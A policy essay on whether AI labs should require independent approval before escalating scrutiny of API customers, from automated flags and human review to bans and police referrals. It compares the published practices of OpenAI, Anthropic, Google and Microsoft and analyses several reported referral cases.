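# Independent sign-off before AI labs escalate scrutiny of individual API customers

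## What is an authorization gate, and which decisions would it govern?

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models mainly through their own chat apps and through an application programming interface (API), which lets a person or organisation connect their own software to a model and pay for what they use. Those who connect software this way are API customers, and the people who use their products are end users.

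Labs run software over this traffic to look for misuse, such as attempts to make weapons or break into computers. An automated flag is a signal from this software that some traffic may break the lab's rules, raised before any person has looked. An escalation is any later step that brings closer scrutiny or a heavier consequence, such as a lab employee reading the data, searching the customer's past requests, closing the account or telling the police. The labs make nearly all of these decisions themselves.

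An authorization gate is a rule that an escalation may not happen until a named decision-maker has approved it against a stated standard. A familiar example is the search warrant, which a judge must approve before the police enter a house. Whether AI labs should adopt a similar rule, and for which escalations, depends on what each escalation does to the customer.

### The escalation ladder

A hypothetical biotech firm with a dozen staff works on harmless modified viruses that carry genes into patients' cells. It also sells an online tool, built on an AI lab's model, that helps researchers at other companies plan similar experiments. One week, a run of questions about these viruses triggers a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories and here scores how dangerous the biology looks.

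A flag gives the lab little information. It means that some text resembles text the lab worries about, and gene therapy shares much of its vocabulary with the misuse of viruses. A flagged gene therapy firm loses some speed and perhaps a few answers. OpenAI tells users who are notified of a flag that the notice does not, by itself, mean the company has found a violation. But a high volume of risky-looking requests can also trigger extra checks on every request the account sends to certain models, including requests unrelated to biology. The checks lapse once recent activity stops meeting the criteria, which could take a long time for a firm whose everyday work triggers the classifier.

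The next step is human review, in which a lab employee or contractor reads the flagged content and decides what it shows. This often helps the customer, because a reviewer who knows the field may quickly recognise ordinary gene-therapy work. Anthropic, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, credits human review with confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, meaning innocent customers whom the system has treated as misusers. But review also weakens confidentiality, because someone outside the customer's firm has now read questions that may reveal an unpublished design. The lab can delete its copy and bind the reviewer to secrecy, but it can't make the reviewer forget, and the firm may never learn that the review took place.

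A single exchange is often inconclusive, so the lab may go on to review the firm's wider history, including weeks of requests, other end users and linked accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* shows why this can be useful with the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Each attempt looks like noise, and only the series reveals the attack. This kind of review requires stored data, but some customers have zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the lab does not store their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy now sets a default of at least 30 days' storage for the company's most capable models, with a temporary ZDR option for some eligible businesses.

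After such a search, the lab knows much more than what the flag was about. It may know what the firm is developing, what its clients are working on and which experiments have failed. Most of this information would be innocent even if one end user turned out to be dangerous, and the firm cannot make it secret again.

Then the lab may restrict the account or close it. OpenAI publishes a process for GPT-5 that closely fits the imagined firm. A classifier sorts requests into risk thresholds. An organisation that repeatedly hits the high ones gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the whole organisation's access to the model. OpenAI's outline includes no human review between the classifier and the cut-off, so a customer can apparently be banned without anyone having read its requests. The firm loses its product, and its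 clients lose the tool they were using. The lab learns nothing new from the ban, and it can't see what a misuser does after moving to another supplier.

A lab can reverse a ban, at least in principle. OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings, suspensions and closures, though it says an appeal does not guarantee the account's return. Reinstatement also does not make up for the weeks offline or bring back clients who left in the meantime. Blocking a single end user is a narrower measure but may be more permanent, because OpenAI cannot currently lift such a block in what it considers a high-confidence case.

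The lab may also warn its competitors. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats to their systems. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists "potential threat actors" as an example. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared information under the agreement and planned a trial with companies outside the Forum. The update gives no count of warnings that named a customer. If a warning named the biotech firm, the lab might learn that others had seen the same pattern, but the firm might lose access to several suppliers at once without knowing why. To undo the warning, the lab would have to retract it and every recipient would have to act on the retraction.

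The last step is referral, a report about a customer or user that the lab sends to the authorities on its own initiative. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a warrant, where the state already has a suspicion and asks for the data. In a referral, the company finds the material by its own criteria and decides whether to report it. The report may include account details as well as text, and once the police pass the material to prosecutors, the purpose shifts from preventing harm to punishment. If the lab later finds it was wrong, it can send a correction, but it has no power to close the investigation.

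Cheon and colleagues compare each stage with the original conversation as well as with the stage just before it, because a series of small changes can carry information a long way without any one of them looking serious. They studied people talking to chatbots, but the method also applies to the firm. There, the steps don't get steadily harder to undo as they get more severe. Reading a customer's history costs the customer no money but can't be undone, while a ban could put a small company out of business but can be lifted by the lab the next morning. Someone who cares most about reversibility would therefore put a gate in a different place from someone who cares most about the size of the loss.

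### Why an API customer is different from a person in a chat app

In a chat app, the user usually holds the account, so a ban falls on the person who typed the words. The flagged questions in the biotech firm's account came from a researcher at one of its client companies. The lab may be unable to identify that researcher, and banning the firm would also cut off all the other researchers who use its service.

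OpenAI lets customers attach an optional safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one end user. The customer can make the code by scrambling an email address or user number, so that the lab can tell users apart without learning their names. The identifiers reduce the chance that one person's misuse cuts off everybody else. Under the rules for hacking-related flags in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer without identifiers may temporarily lose access for its entire organisation, whereas a customer with them may have only the one user suspended, after human review and warnings.

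Neither the firm nor its users may have done anything wrong. Anthropic reports misuse that involved stolen credentials of business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring. A firm whose credentials were stolen would want the lab to investigate quickly.

The lab would also be looking at different material. The very private things people tell chatbots are mostly about themselves, while the firm's traffic might contain trade secrets and data about patients who have never heard of the lab. Customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that any human reviewer had to be one of their own staff, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Anthropic has since designed a scheme that sends flags to the customer.

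Customers may also buy access to a model through another company. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and assures customers that their prompts are not available to OpenAI. If the biotech firm had bought access there, Microsoft's employees could read its prompts, but OpenAI could not. A gate that bound only the model's developer would not cover this customer.

Companies are easier to scrutinise in one respect, because they usually have a registered address, a contract and someone who answers the phone. The lab can ask what the work is for before it does anything drastic, or even before it grants access. Checks of who a customer is and what they intend are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking.

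### The four parts of a gate

A gate for the imagined firm might bar anyone at the lab from searching the firm's past requests until an outside reviewer with a biology background agrees that the flagged exchange gives specific grounds to suspect weapons work. If the lab believed an attack was close, it could search at once but would have to seek approval within 24 hours. A gate needs only the four elements in this example: the step it controls, the person who decides, the standard of evidence, and the exception for emergencies.

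An authorization gate needs a trigger narrow enough to recognise. "Escalation" is too broad, since it covers everything from a first glance to a call to the police. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2021) argue in *Effective Oversight of Large-Scale Surveillance Activities* that, for state surveillance, authorization matters both when an agency collects data and when it accesses what it has collected. Similarly, a lab's gate could apply to keeping 30 days of a customer's traffic or to reading it.

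Some companies already have authorization gates. Microsoft lets its reviewers open a customer's flagged prompts only after a team manager approves the request, which probably stops idle browsing. This is not independent sign-off, which requires approval by someone who did not build the case and does not answer to those who did. Outsiders can also lose their independence over time. Murray and colleagues describe "case hardening", in which overseers gradually come to identify with the agency they oversee, and an outsider who handled one lab's requests every day would face the same pull. To count as a gate, the decision must also be binding. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023) records that in France, a negative opinion from the expert commission on surveillance used to be advice that the prime minister could ignore. Since a 2021 reform, it blocks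 the measure unless a high court rules otherwise.

Present practice is loosest in the standard of evidence. Anthropic may warn, slow, limit, suspend or terminate a customer "if we suspect that you may have violated" its usage policy, so the same low standard applies to a warning and to termination. A gate could require stronger evidence the more an action would harm the customer, for instance a specific ground for suspicion before a search of the customer's history and a finding that misuse is more likely than not before a ban.

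The rules for emergencies are the hardest to write. The same agency's 2017 volume of *Surveillance by intelligence services* describes two approaches. Belgium speeds up approval. In extreme urgency, the head of the service needs only the commission president's agreement, and the authorisation lasts at most 48 hours. France moves the commission's review to afterwards. In an absolute emergency, the prime minister may act first but must inform the commission within 24 hours. Under another set of emergency rules in the volume, the service must destroy the data if the overseers later refuse. A lab could copy that rule for a search by deleting the notes, or for a ban by restoring the account. It could not do so for a referral, the step where a real emergency is most likely, because the police would already have the report.

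### Approval before and checks after

Murray and colleagues divide oversight into authorization before a measure starts, supervision while it runs, and review after it ends. A gate is a form of authorization. People sometimes propose appeals and audits as substitutes, but these are forms of review.

An appeal is a customer's request that the lab, or someone above it, reconsider a decision, so the customer has to know about the decision first. The biotech firm would notice a ban within minutes and could appeal. It would not notice that a reviewer had read three weeks of its research, and if it found out, an appeal could not undo the reading.

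An auditor examines a sample of past decisions, looking for a reviewer who reads too widely or a classifier that keeps flagging the same kind of innocent business. The findings can change how the lab treats the next firm. Audits need good records, such as Anthropic's tamper-proof log of every instance of staff access to retained data. Their great advantage over a gate is that they delay nothing, but the two work better together. The 2017 volume recommends prior approval partly because it makes later review meaningful, presumably because it requires a written justification that an auditor can compare with what happened. Murray and colleagues also warn against excusing a weak stage of oversight on the grounds that another stage will make up for it.

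### What a gate might protect and what it might cost

One reason for a gate is to protect innocent firms, which now depend on the lab's own judgment at every step. Another is to prevent abuse of the lab's power. An employee could use a safety check as a pretext to read a rival's research, or a government could pressure a lab to report a business the government dislikes. Customers could want a decision-maker the lab can't overrule even if such abuses were rare.

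One argument against a gate is that the flag may be right. If one of the firm's end users really is working on a weapon, that person keeps access to the model, or the police remain uninformed, while the lab waits for approval. In biology, a single missed misuser (a false negative) could do more harm than a great many wrongly suspended accounts. How the two kinds of error compare depends on how often flags are wrong.

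A gate would have some drawbacks for the customers it is meant to protect. The decision-maker has to see the evidence, so one more person outside the firm reads its data. If a lab needs permission for a person to review an account but not for software to block it, the lab has a reason to let the software block it. The biotech firm would then lose its access without review by a person who could have quickly recognised its work as gene therapy.

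## How do AI companies decide today?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each publish rules for handling suspected misuse of the models they sell. All four cover the steps from automated flag to ban, and OpenAI and Anthropic also publish some information about referral. None of the rules requires approval from outside the company for any of these steps. The companies differ in who reads the data, how strong the evidence must be and how much warning a customer gets.

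### What raises a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how the company handles threats of violence in ChatGPT. It lists the company's detection tools, including classifiers, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering), blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones. Anthropic mostly uses versions of its own model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company prompts or trains each version to spot particular violations and can run several at once during a conversation.

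Microsoft discloses the most about how it combines individual flags into a case against a customer. Its software scores a customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, which try to trick a model into dropping its safeguards, raise the score.

None of the four companies publishes the score or count at which it acts. They have a good reason, since a misuser who knew the threshold could stay just below it, but customers can't tell how close they are to it. The details matter a lot for a firm with many end users. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings for API customers to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account", but doesn't specify whether a threshold is a count of violations or a rate. If it is a count, a product with 10,000 users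 will reach it far sooner than one with 100, even if the same share of users misbehave. If it is a rate, a few dangerous users could go unnoticed in a large product.

OpenAI has separate API rules for biology and chemistry and for hacking. The biology and chemistry rules set out the GPT-5 process that could cut off the imagined biotech firm after about seven days. They still mention only GPT-5, although the sample code beside them now calls GPT-6.1 Terra, so customers using newer models can't be sure the same timetable applies. The hacking rules cover models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI warns that it is still calibrating these checks and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

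A customer often learns of a flag from its own software. Under the hacking rules, its requests start to fail with the error code "cyber_policy". If the customer has zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer. Under the biology rules, the mildest measure is to delay an answer while OpenAI runs extra checks. If the checks fail, the user receives nothing.

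### Who may read the flagged content

When software flags a ChatGPT account or conversation, trained OpenAI staff assess it. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for more detailed human review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or may carry out an act of violence. The reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at "any relevant patterns of behavior over time" because, OpenAI says, software can detect a worrying signal but miss the user's intent. So the same job can include reading a flagged message and searching the user's history, which are separate steps on the escalation ladder. Requiring sign-off before history searches would split that job in two, and some innocent users would then wait longer for a reviewer to see the context that clears them.

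OpenAI gives much less detail about how it reviews API traffic. In its API rules, it explicitly promises human review in only one situation, before it suspends a single end user over suspected hacking.

At Microsoft, an AI model usually does the first review. An employee reviews the content when the model's confidence is too low or automated review is unavailable. After getting the manager's approval described earlier, the employee retrieves individual requests by ID number and may open only content that the software has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, Microsoft uses reviewers located there. As written, this policy is narrower than OpenAI's practice, though "pattern" could be interpreted very broadly.

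Google's *Abuse monitoring* rules for the Gemini API, which it sells directly to developers, let authorised employees review a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". For business customers who buy Gemini through Google Cloud, the rules depend on their contract. If a customer is on the standard online terms, Google may log suspicious prompts and its employees may read them. Customers who have signed a Master Agreement, a separate contract with Google, are exempt by default.

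Microsoft has a similar exemption from human review, but only customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply. Whether a person reads a customer's prompts therefore depends on the type of customer as well as on how suspicious the prompts look. A biotech firm with a dozen staff would probably not qualify for either exemption.

Microsoft can still use software to scan the traffic of customers who are exempt from human review, but it warns that detection may be less accurate when nobody checks the results. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access and may ask the customer to accept human review to reduce the risk of further limits. These customers already face the trade-off that requiring sign-off before human review would create.

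Anthropic publishes less about who reads customers' data. Its *Usage Policy* puts the Safeguards Team in charge of detection and monitoring but sets no conditions that must be met before a team member opens a customer's data.

Two companies monitor some API customers. Google Cloud sells Claude and GPT models, and for the most capable of these it logs every prompt and response. Both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, customers must also share this data with Anthropic. Google's employees may read flagged prompts and can suspend the customer's Google Cloud services. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud provider.

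### Blocking one end user or the whole organisation

Customers can use OpenAI's safety identifiers to tell their end users apart. A customer that does so has to send a user's code with every request and set it separately for each OpenAI interface, because it does not carry over. For visitors who don't log in, OpenAI suggests using a session code instead.

Once OpenAI blocks an identifier, all later GPT-5 requests with that identifier fail with an "identifier blocked" error. OpenAI currently uses these blocks for suspicious biology and chemistry, and as of late 2026 it still cannot lift them.

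The hacking rules are more forgiving. Suspensions under them are temporary, and customers can contact support if they want access back before the seven-day period ends. An end user whom OpenAI wrongly suspects of hacking may therefore regain access within a week, but one it wrongly blocks over biology has no clear way to do so.

A blocked researcher at one of the biotech firm's clients would have no OpenAI account and so no appeal link. The firm might hear about the block, since OpenAI lets customers route notices about an identifier to their own support staff. But even if the firm investigated and concluded that the researcher was innocent, OpenAI could not restore the old identifier. The firm could issue a new one, but OpenAI also asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and it has no published procedure for telling a legitimate replacement from an attempt to evade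 the block.

An organisation that uses identifiers can still lose its access over repeated violations. Identifiers also reduce privacy, because a stable code lets OpenAI link one person's requests over months, even if it never learns the person's name. That loss of privacy is probably worth accepting for a firm whose whole product depends on the model.

Anthropic accepts similar optional codes for end users and asks customers to scramble them. Its *API Safeguards Tools* explains that the codes let the company pinpoint violations more precisely, but does not promise to limit a suspension to the person concerned. Anthropic leaves much of the policing to customers and suggests that they warn, slow down or suspend end users who repeatedly break the rules. Google's and Microsoft's monitoring rules include no equivalent code, and both companies sanction the customer.

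### Warnings, bans and appeals

Anthropic's commercial terms, its contract with business customers, set a somewhat higher bar for suspension than its *Usage Policy*, which requires only suspicion. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a third-party log of companies' terms, Anthropic may suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer "or any User" is breaking certain rules. Reasonable belief should at least require grounds that Anthropic could explain to someone else. But the clause covers any user, so one researcher at a biotech firm could give Anthropic grounds to suspend the whole firm.

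OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately when it decides that a ChatGPT user has committed what it calls a bannable offence. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. For some lesser violations, OpenAI first sends a warning and gives the account holder time to fix the problem.

Google lists four measures for the Gemini API: an email asking about the customer's use, temporary limits, a temporary suspension and permanent closure. It reserves closure for serious violations, as a last resort, but closure can extend to other Google services. A mistaken judgment about a customer's prompts could then cut the customer off from services that have nothing to do with AI.

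Microsoft comes closest to offering a hearing. When it confirms abuse above its threshold, it emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Suspected weapons work would presumably count as severe, so a firm wrongly suspected of it might lose access before it can respond.

Anthropic does not generally promise a warning before a ban. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately* compares the company's help pages and finds one that promises a warning before suspension, but only in the narrow context of content moderation and reporting. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Belo, an Argentine startup, lost access to Claude for 60 employees after an email that did not explain which rule it had broken, and that its only route of appeal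 was an online form. The account comes largely from Belo and concerns employees who used Claude in their own work.

If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold, a member can click "Request a review" to ask the Safeguards Team, which also enforces the rules, to review the decision. OpenAI reviews appeals itself and Google sends a link for submitting them, but neither company says who decides appeals or promises that those people had no part in the original decision. Microsoft's monitoring rules give customers a chance to explain but no other form of appeal.

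### Telling the authorities

OpenAI handles most violations, including most bans for violence, without involving anyone but the user. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria that the company does not publish. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI does not say whether these experts are employees or whether their advice can stop a referral.

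OpenAI changed its criteria after a case in Canada and now describes them as flexible. It can treat a risk as imminent and credible even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. This should catch more people who are planning violence without sharing the details, but it probably also catches more people who are only venting or writing fiction.

OpenAI wrote this standard for conversations in ChatGPT, and it fits the biotech firm's case badly because someone trying to make a dangerous virus might work for months before any harm was imminent. Neither OpenAI's biology rules nor its hacking rules set a separate standard for referral, so API customers can't tell what would lead OpenAI to report them.

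OpenAI is much more specific about cases in which the police approach it first. Its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026), requires a warrant or its equivalent before the American company hands over the content of a user's requests, and at least a subpoena for other account information. Its Irish company, which serves most of Europe, requires an order that a judge has authorised. The policy makes an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI also promises to notify the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional.

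These protections apply only to requests. A detective normally needs a judge's approval to read the biotech firm's prompts, but if OpenAI's staff decide to send them to the detective, the published rules require neither a judge's approval nor notice to the firm. One defence of this difference is that the police can force a company to hand over data, whereas a company that volunteers it is more like a worried neighbour who calls them. But the result for the firm is the same, since the police have its prompts either way.

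Anthropic also requires valid legal process for government requests, except in emergencies, and notifies users in most cases. It commits to reporting, on its own initiative, child sexual abuse material, activity that facilitates its production, and situations in which a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. The *Usage Policy* contains no similar commitment for weapons, hacking or other violence, and no standard for when Anthropic would report them.

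Anthropic has a broader disclosure rule for consumers. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that, from 8 July 2026, Anthropic's revised privacy policy would let it share conversations with law enforcement based on its own "good faith belief". *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026) describes this as the end of a subpoena requirement. That probably overstates the change, because an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already let the company disclose personal data when it judged this necessary to protect someone's health or safety.

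The new rule reportedly does not apply to corporate or API customers. The earlier *Privacy Policy* also excluded personal data that Anthropic processes for businesses, and left those businesses responsible for it. API customers are therefore outside Anthropic's broadest disclosure rule, and the *Usage Policy* doesn't set a narrower one for them, so what Anthropic may report about them depends on their contracts and the law.

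The last step in Google's and Microsoft's monitoring rules is terminating the customer's access, and the rules don't mention referral. None of the four companies' rules cover warning other labs about a customer.

### Who decides at each step

In the table, "none published" means that the rules discussed above don't address the point. Only Microsoft's check on human review requires a second person to agree, and that person is a manager inside the company.

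| Step | Company | Who decides | Published standard | Notice to the customer | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | OpenAI | Software | Risk thresholds, with no figures | Error codes; warning email after repeated high-risk requests | Nobody |
| Automated flag | Anthropic | Software | Account-wide thresholds for warnings, with no figures | Warning | Nobody |
| Automated flag | Google | Software | Suspected breach of its use policies | None published | Nobody |
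| Automated flag | Microsoft | Software | Frequency, severity and apparent intent, with no cut-off | None until Microsoft confirms abuse | Nobody |
| Human review, including past requests | OpenAI | Trained staff | Any flag in ChatGPT; little published for the API | None published | Nobody |
| Human review, including past requests | Anthropic | Safeguards Team | None published | None published | None published |
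| Human review, including past requests | Google | Authorised employees | Suspicious activity; some contracts exempt the customer | Google may ask for clarification | Nobody |
| Human review, including past requests | Microsoft | Authorised employees | Flagged content that automated review cannot settle; some customers are exempt | None published | A team manager |
| Restriction or ban | OpenAI | Trained staff for ChatGPT; no human role described for GPT-5 cut-offs in the API | Bannable offence in ChatGPT; repeated high-risk requests in the API | Usually a warning email and about seven days under the GPT-5 rules | Nobody |
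| Restriction or ban | Anthropic | Safeguards Team | Suspicion, or reasonable belief under the commercial terms | Possible warning, with no general promise | None published |
| Restriction or ban | Google | Google; no team named | Unresolved, recurring or severe abuse; serious violations for closure of Gemini API access | Possible email or request for clarification | Nobody |
| Restriction or ban | Microsoft | Microsoft; no team named | Unresolved, recurring or severe abuse | Email, usually with a chance to explain | Nobody |
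| Referral | OpenAI | OpenAI staff, with expert advice on difficult cases | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, written for ChatGPT | None published | Nobody; experts advise |
| Referral | Anthropic | No team named | Child sexual abuse and exploitation; none published for other misuse by API customers | None published | None published |
| Referral | Google | None published | None published | None published | None published |
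| Referral | Microsoft | None published | None published | None published | None published |

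## What do the known police cases show?

Staff at AI companies decide alone whether to report a user to the police, and outsiders usually learn of the decision only if violence, an arrest or a news story follows. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are known in some detail. In one, OpenAI banned a user without reporting them to the police, and about eight months later the user killed eight people. In the other three, Anthropic reported people who had typed threats to its chatbot, Claude. All four people were using consumer chat apps, so only some of the lessons apply to API customers.

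### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account during its scans for misuse. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government in a letter that human reviewers had considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Reportedly, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some of them wanted to call the police. The letter does not mention any disagreement.

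In February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

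O'Leary sent the letter on 26 February, two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers. OpenAI's looser criteria no longer depend on the user mentioning a target, means and timing, and O'Leary wrote that under them the company would refer the account "if it were discovered today". The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and regular checks of the thresholds in its detection software.

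Some of the loosening seems to have come before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago". But a looser standard helps only when somebody reviews an account, and O'Leary does not mention any new review of users whom OpenAI had banned under the old standard. If staff had reviewed those bans when the criteria changed, they might have referred this account before February.

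Requiring independent sign-off on police referrals would not have helped, because OpenAI had decided not to make a referral and would have had nothing to submit. Requiring sign-off on bans would have put the account in front of an outside reviewer, but only to decide whether the ban was fair, which it was. To make a difference, the reviewer would have needed the power to review decisions not to refer, or the employees who disagreed would have needed a way to take the case outside the company. If the reports of a disagreement are right, someone might well have used it.

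Even then, the outsider might have agreed with OpenAI, because anyone bound by the June 2025 threshold would have read the same conversations and looked for the same imminent plan. O'Leary claims that the same account would lead to a referral under the new criteria, which suggests that the standard mattered more than who applied it.

It is unclear how much planning a reviewer could have found. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the perpetrator relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting, while O'Leary writes that OpenAI had found no such planning when it banned the account. Both could be true if the planning came later, on the second account, in which case no reviewer could have seen it in June. A referral would have given the police about eight months' notice of a troubled person, but whether they could have prevented the shooting depends on what else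 they knew and what the law allowed them to do.

### The Florida arrest

At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun and called the situation a "last chance", according to the arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

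Investigators wrote that Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, which went to a human review team because of their severity, and that the team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge dated 30 September, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November. The sheriff said the woman had described using AI like a "diary".

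This sequence of events comes from the police, and Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October (Constantin, 2026, *'You are never truly anonymous'*). The company's published policies are consistent with the arrest report but don't show which rule its staff applied. The good-faith rule in its consumer privacy policy covers serious harm to people or property, while the emergency exception in its rules for government requests covers only imminent physical harm or death. A threat to shoot people the day after getting a gun would probably meet either standard, but a threat to damage a building might meet only the first.

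The charge depends partly on whether another person could view the threat. Florida Statute 836.10 covers written or electronic threats to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, but only if the writer sends them in a way that lets someone else view them. Someone who writes the same words in a paper diary and locks it in a drawer has not committed this offence. A conversation with a chatbot would be much like the diary if only software ever processed it. But Anthropic's staff may read flagged conversations, so a prosecutor could argue that the company's review policy allowed another person to view the threat. On that argument, the monitoring that exposed the threat also helped make it a crime.

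The defence could reply that the woman did not expect a reader. Since 2023, the US Supreme Court has required prosecutors in threat cases to prove that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. That is harder to prove about someone who thought she was writing a diary. Requiring independent sign-off before human review would not remove the problem, because the statute's test is whether another person may view the message, and someone still could after sign-off.

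An independent decision-maker would have seen a named target, a claim to have a new gun and a hint that time was short. These nearly match the target, means and timing a cautious reviewer would look for, so almost anyone would have approved the referral. If approval had taken more than an hour or two, the emergency exception should have applied.

Sign-off could still have affected what Anthropic sent. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary has probably typed a lot that is irrelevant to the police. The police needed her identity and the threatening messages, and an outside reviewer could have limited the report to those. The published accounts don't establish how much Anthropic handed over. The reviewer also could not have controlled what happened after the referral. A reviewer might approve one hoping that an officer will check on someone in distress, and it may lead to a felony prosecution.

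### When the lab is the alleged target

Two of the three cases involved threats against Anthropic. The third concerned the safety of a Florida sheriff's office, in which Anthropic had no stake of its own.

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site that obtained the police report, that he had been joking. By 4 September police had neither arrested nor charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Standard, "This is our safeguards process working as intended." *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the Standard's findings.

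Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* dates the call to the previous year. The later date is more likely, because the Florida conversation was at least the third to reach the police since August, according to a Tom's Hardware headline linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

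According to the police report, Anthropic told officers that the man intended to kill the company's employees, but it did not give them the conversation. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter who wrote about the case for the American Prospect in September 2026, says that Anthropic refused to show the messages to the police and cited an internal policy. The refusal had the benefit of keeping the rest of the man's conversation private, but it also meant that the police had to assess a threat from a summary by the people it was aimed at. They could not check whether the messages read like a plan or a bad joke.

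Anthropic had good reason to be frightened. Days after the August messages, according to press reports that Brinsa cites, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But frightened people are poor judges of tone, and Anthropic also has an incentive to report too much. Its own staff may die if it ignores a real threat, while someone else gets the police visit if it reports a joke. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that AI companies also face significant liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. He expects the pressure to over-report to grow as the public comes to dislike the companies more.

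The target of a threat may also know things that an outsider does not. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and the Journal reported that the company's security staff had already been tracking several people later involved in incidents that the company reported to police. Such a file could reveal that an apparent joke is the fifth in a series, but it could also make one angry message from a critic look like part of a pattern. Boguslaw, whose article is openly hostile to Anthropic, describes the company's monitoring of protests and activists but does not report that security staff search Claude conversations for this purpose. An outsider asked to approve a referral would need to see any such file and know how the person came to be in it.

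Independent sign-off would probably have improved this referral more than any of the others. An outsider who had not been threatened in the conversation could have read it and described it to the police, since Anthropic would not give it to them. Judges similarly hand a case to a colleague when they are personally involved. The outsider might well have approved the call, because a claim to have bought a rifle for use against a named person is hard to ignore, but the police would have had a more trustworthy description of the conversation.

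There was also time for a second opinion. More than three and a half days passed between the man's message and the call, although it is not public when an employee first read the message. If Anthropic thought an attack was close, it should not have waited over a weekend, and otherwise it could have taken a day to get the second opinion.

The other case began on 24 November 2026, when a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, got angry at Claude's answers. The Korean news report *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) says he wrote that he would come to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and that he would send explosives by freight. Anthropic gave the message and the man's user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. They traced him through his IP address and went to his home on 2 December, with a tactical unit standing by. New Vision's *Police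 raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that officers found nothing dangerous and closed the case. The man said he had sworn at the chatbot in anger and had not meant it.

This time Anthropic did pass on the message itself. With sign-off, an outsider would have read a furious outburst from a man across the Pacific from the building he was threatening. The outsider might have suggested something milder first, such as warning the people who handle deliveries at the headquarters and watching the account for a few days, or might have approved the referral, since the FBI, unlike a lab, can find out whether a person has bought explosives. I think either choice would have been reasonable, but someone other than the company he had threatened should have made it.

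Eight days passed between the message and the police visit. An extra day for approval would have made little difference to anyone's safety.

### Judging referrals with hindsight

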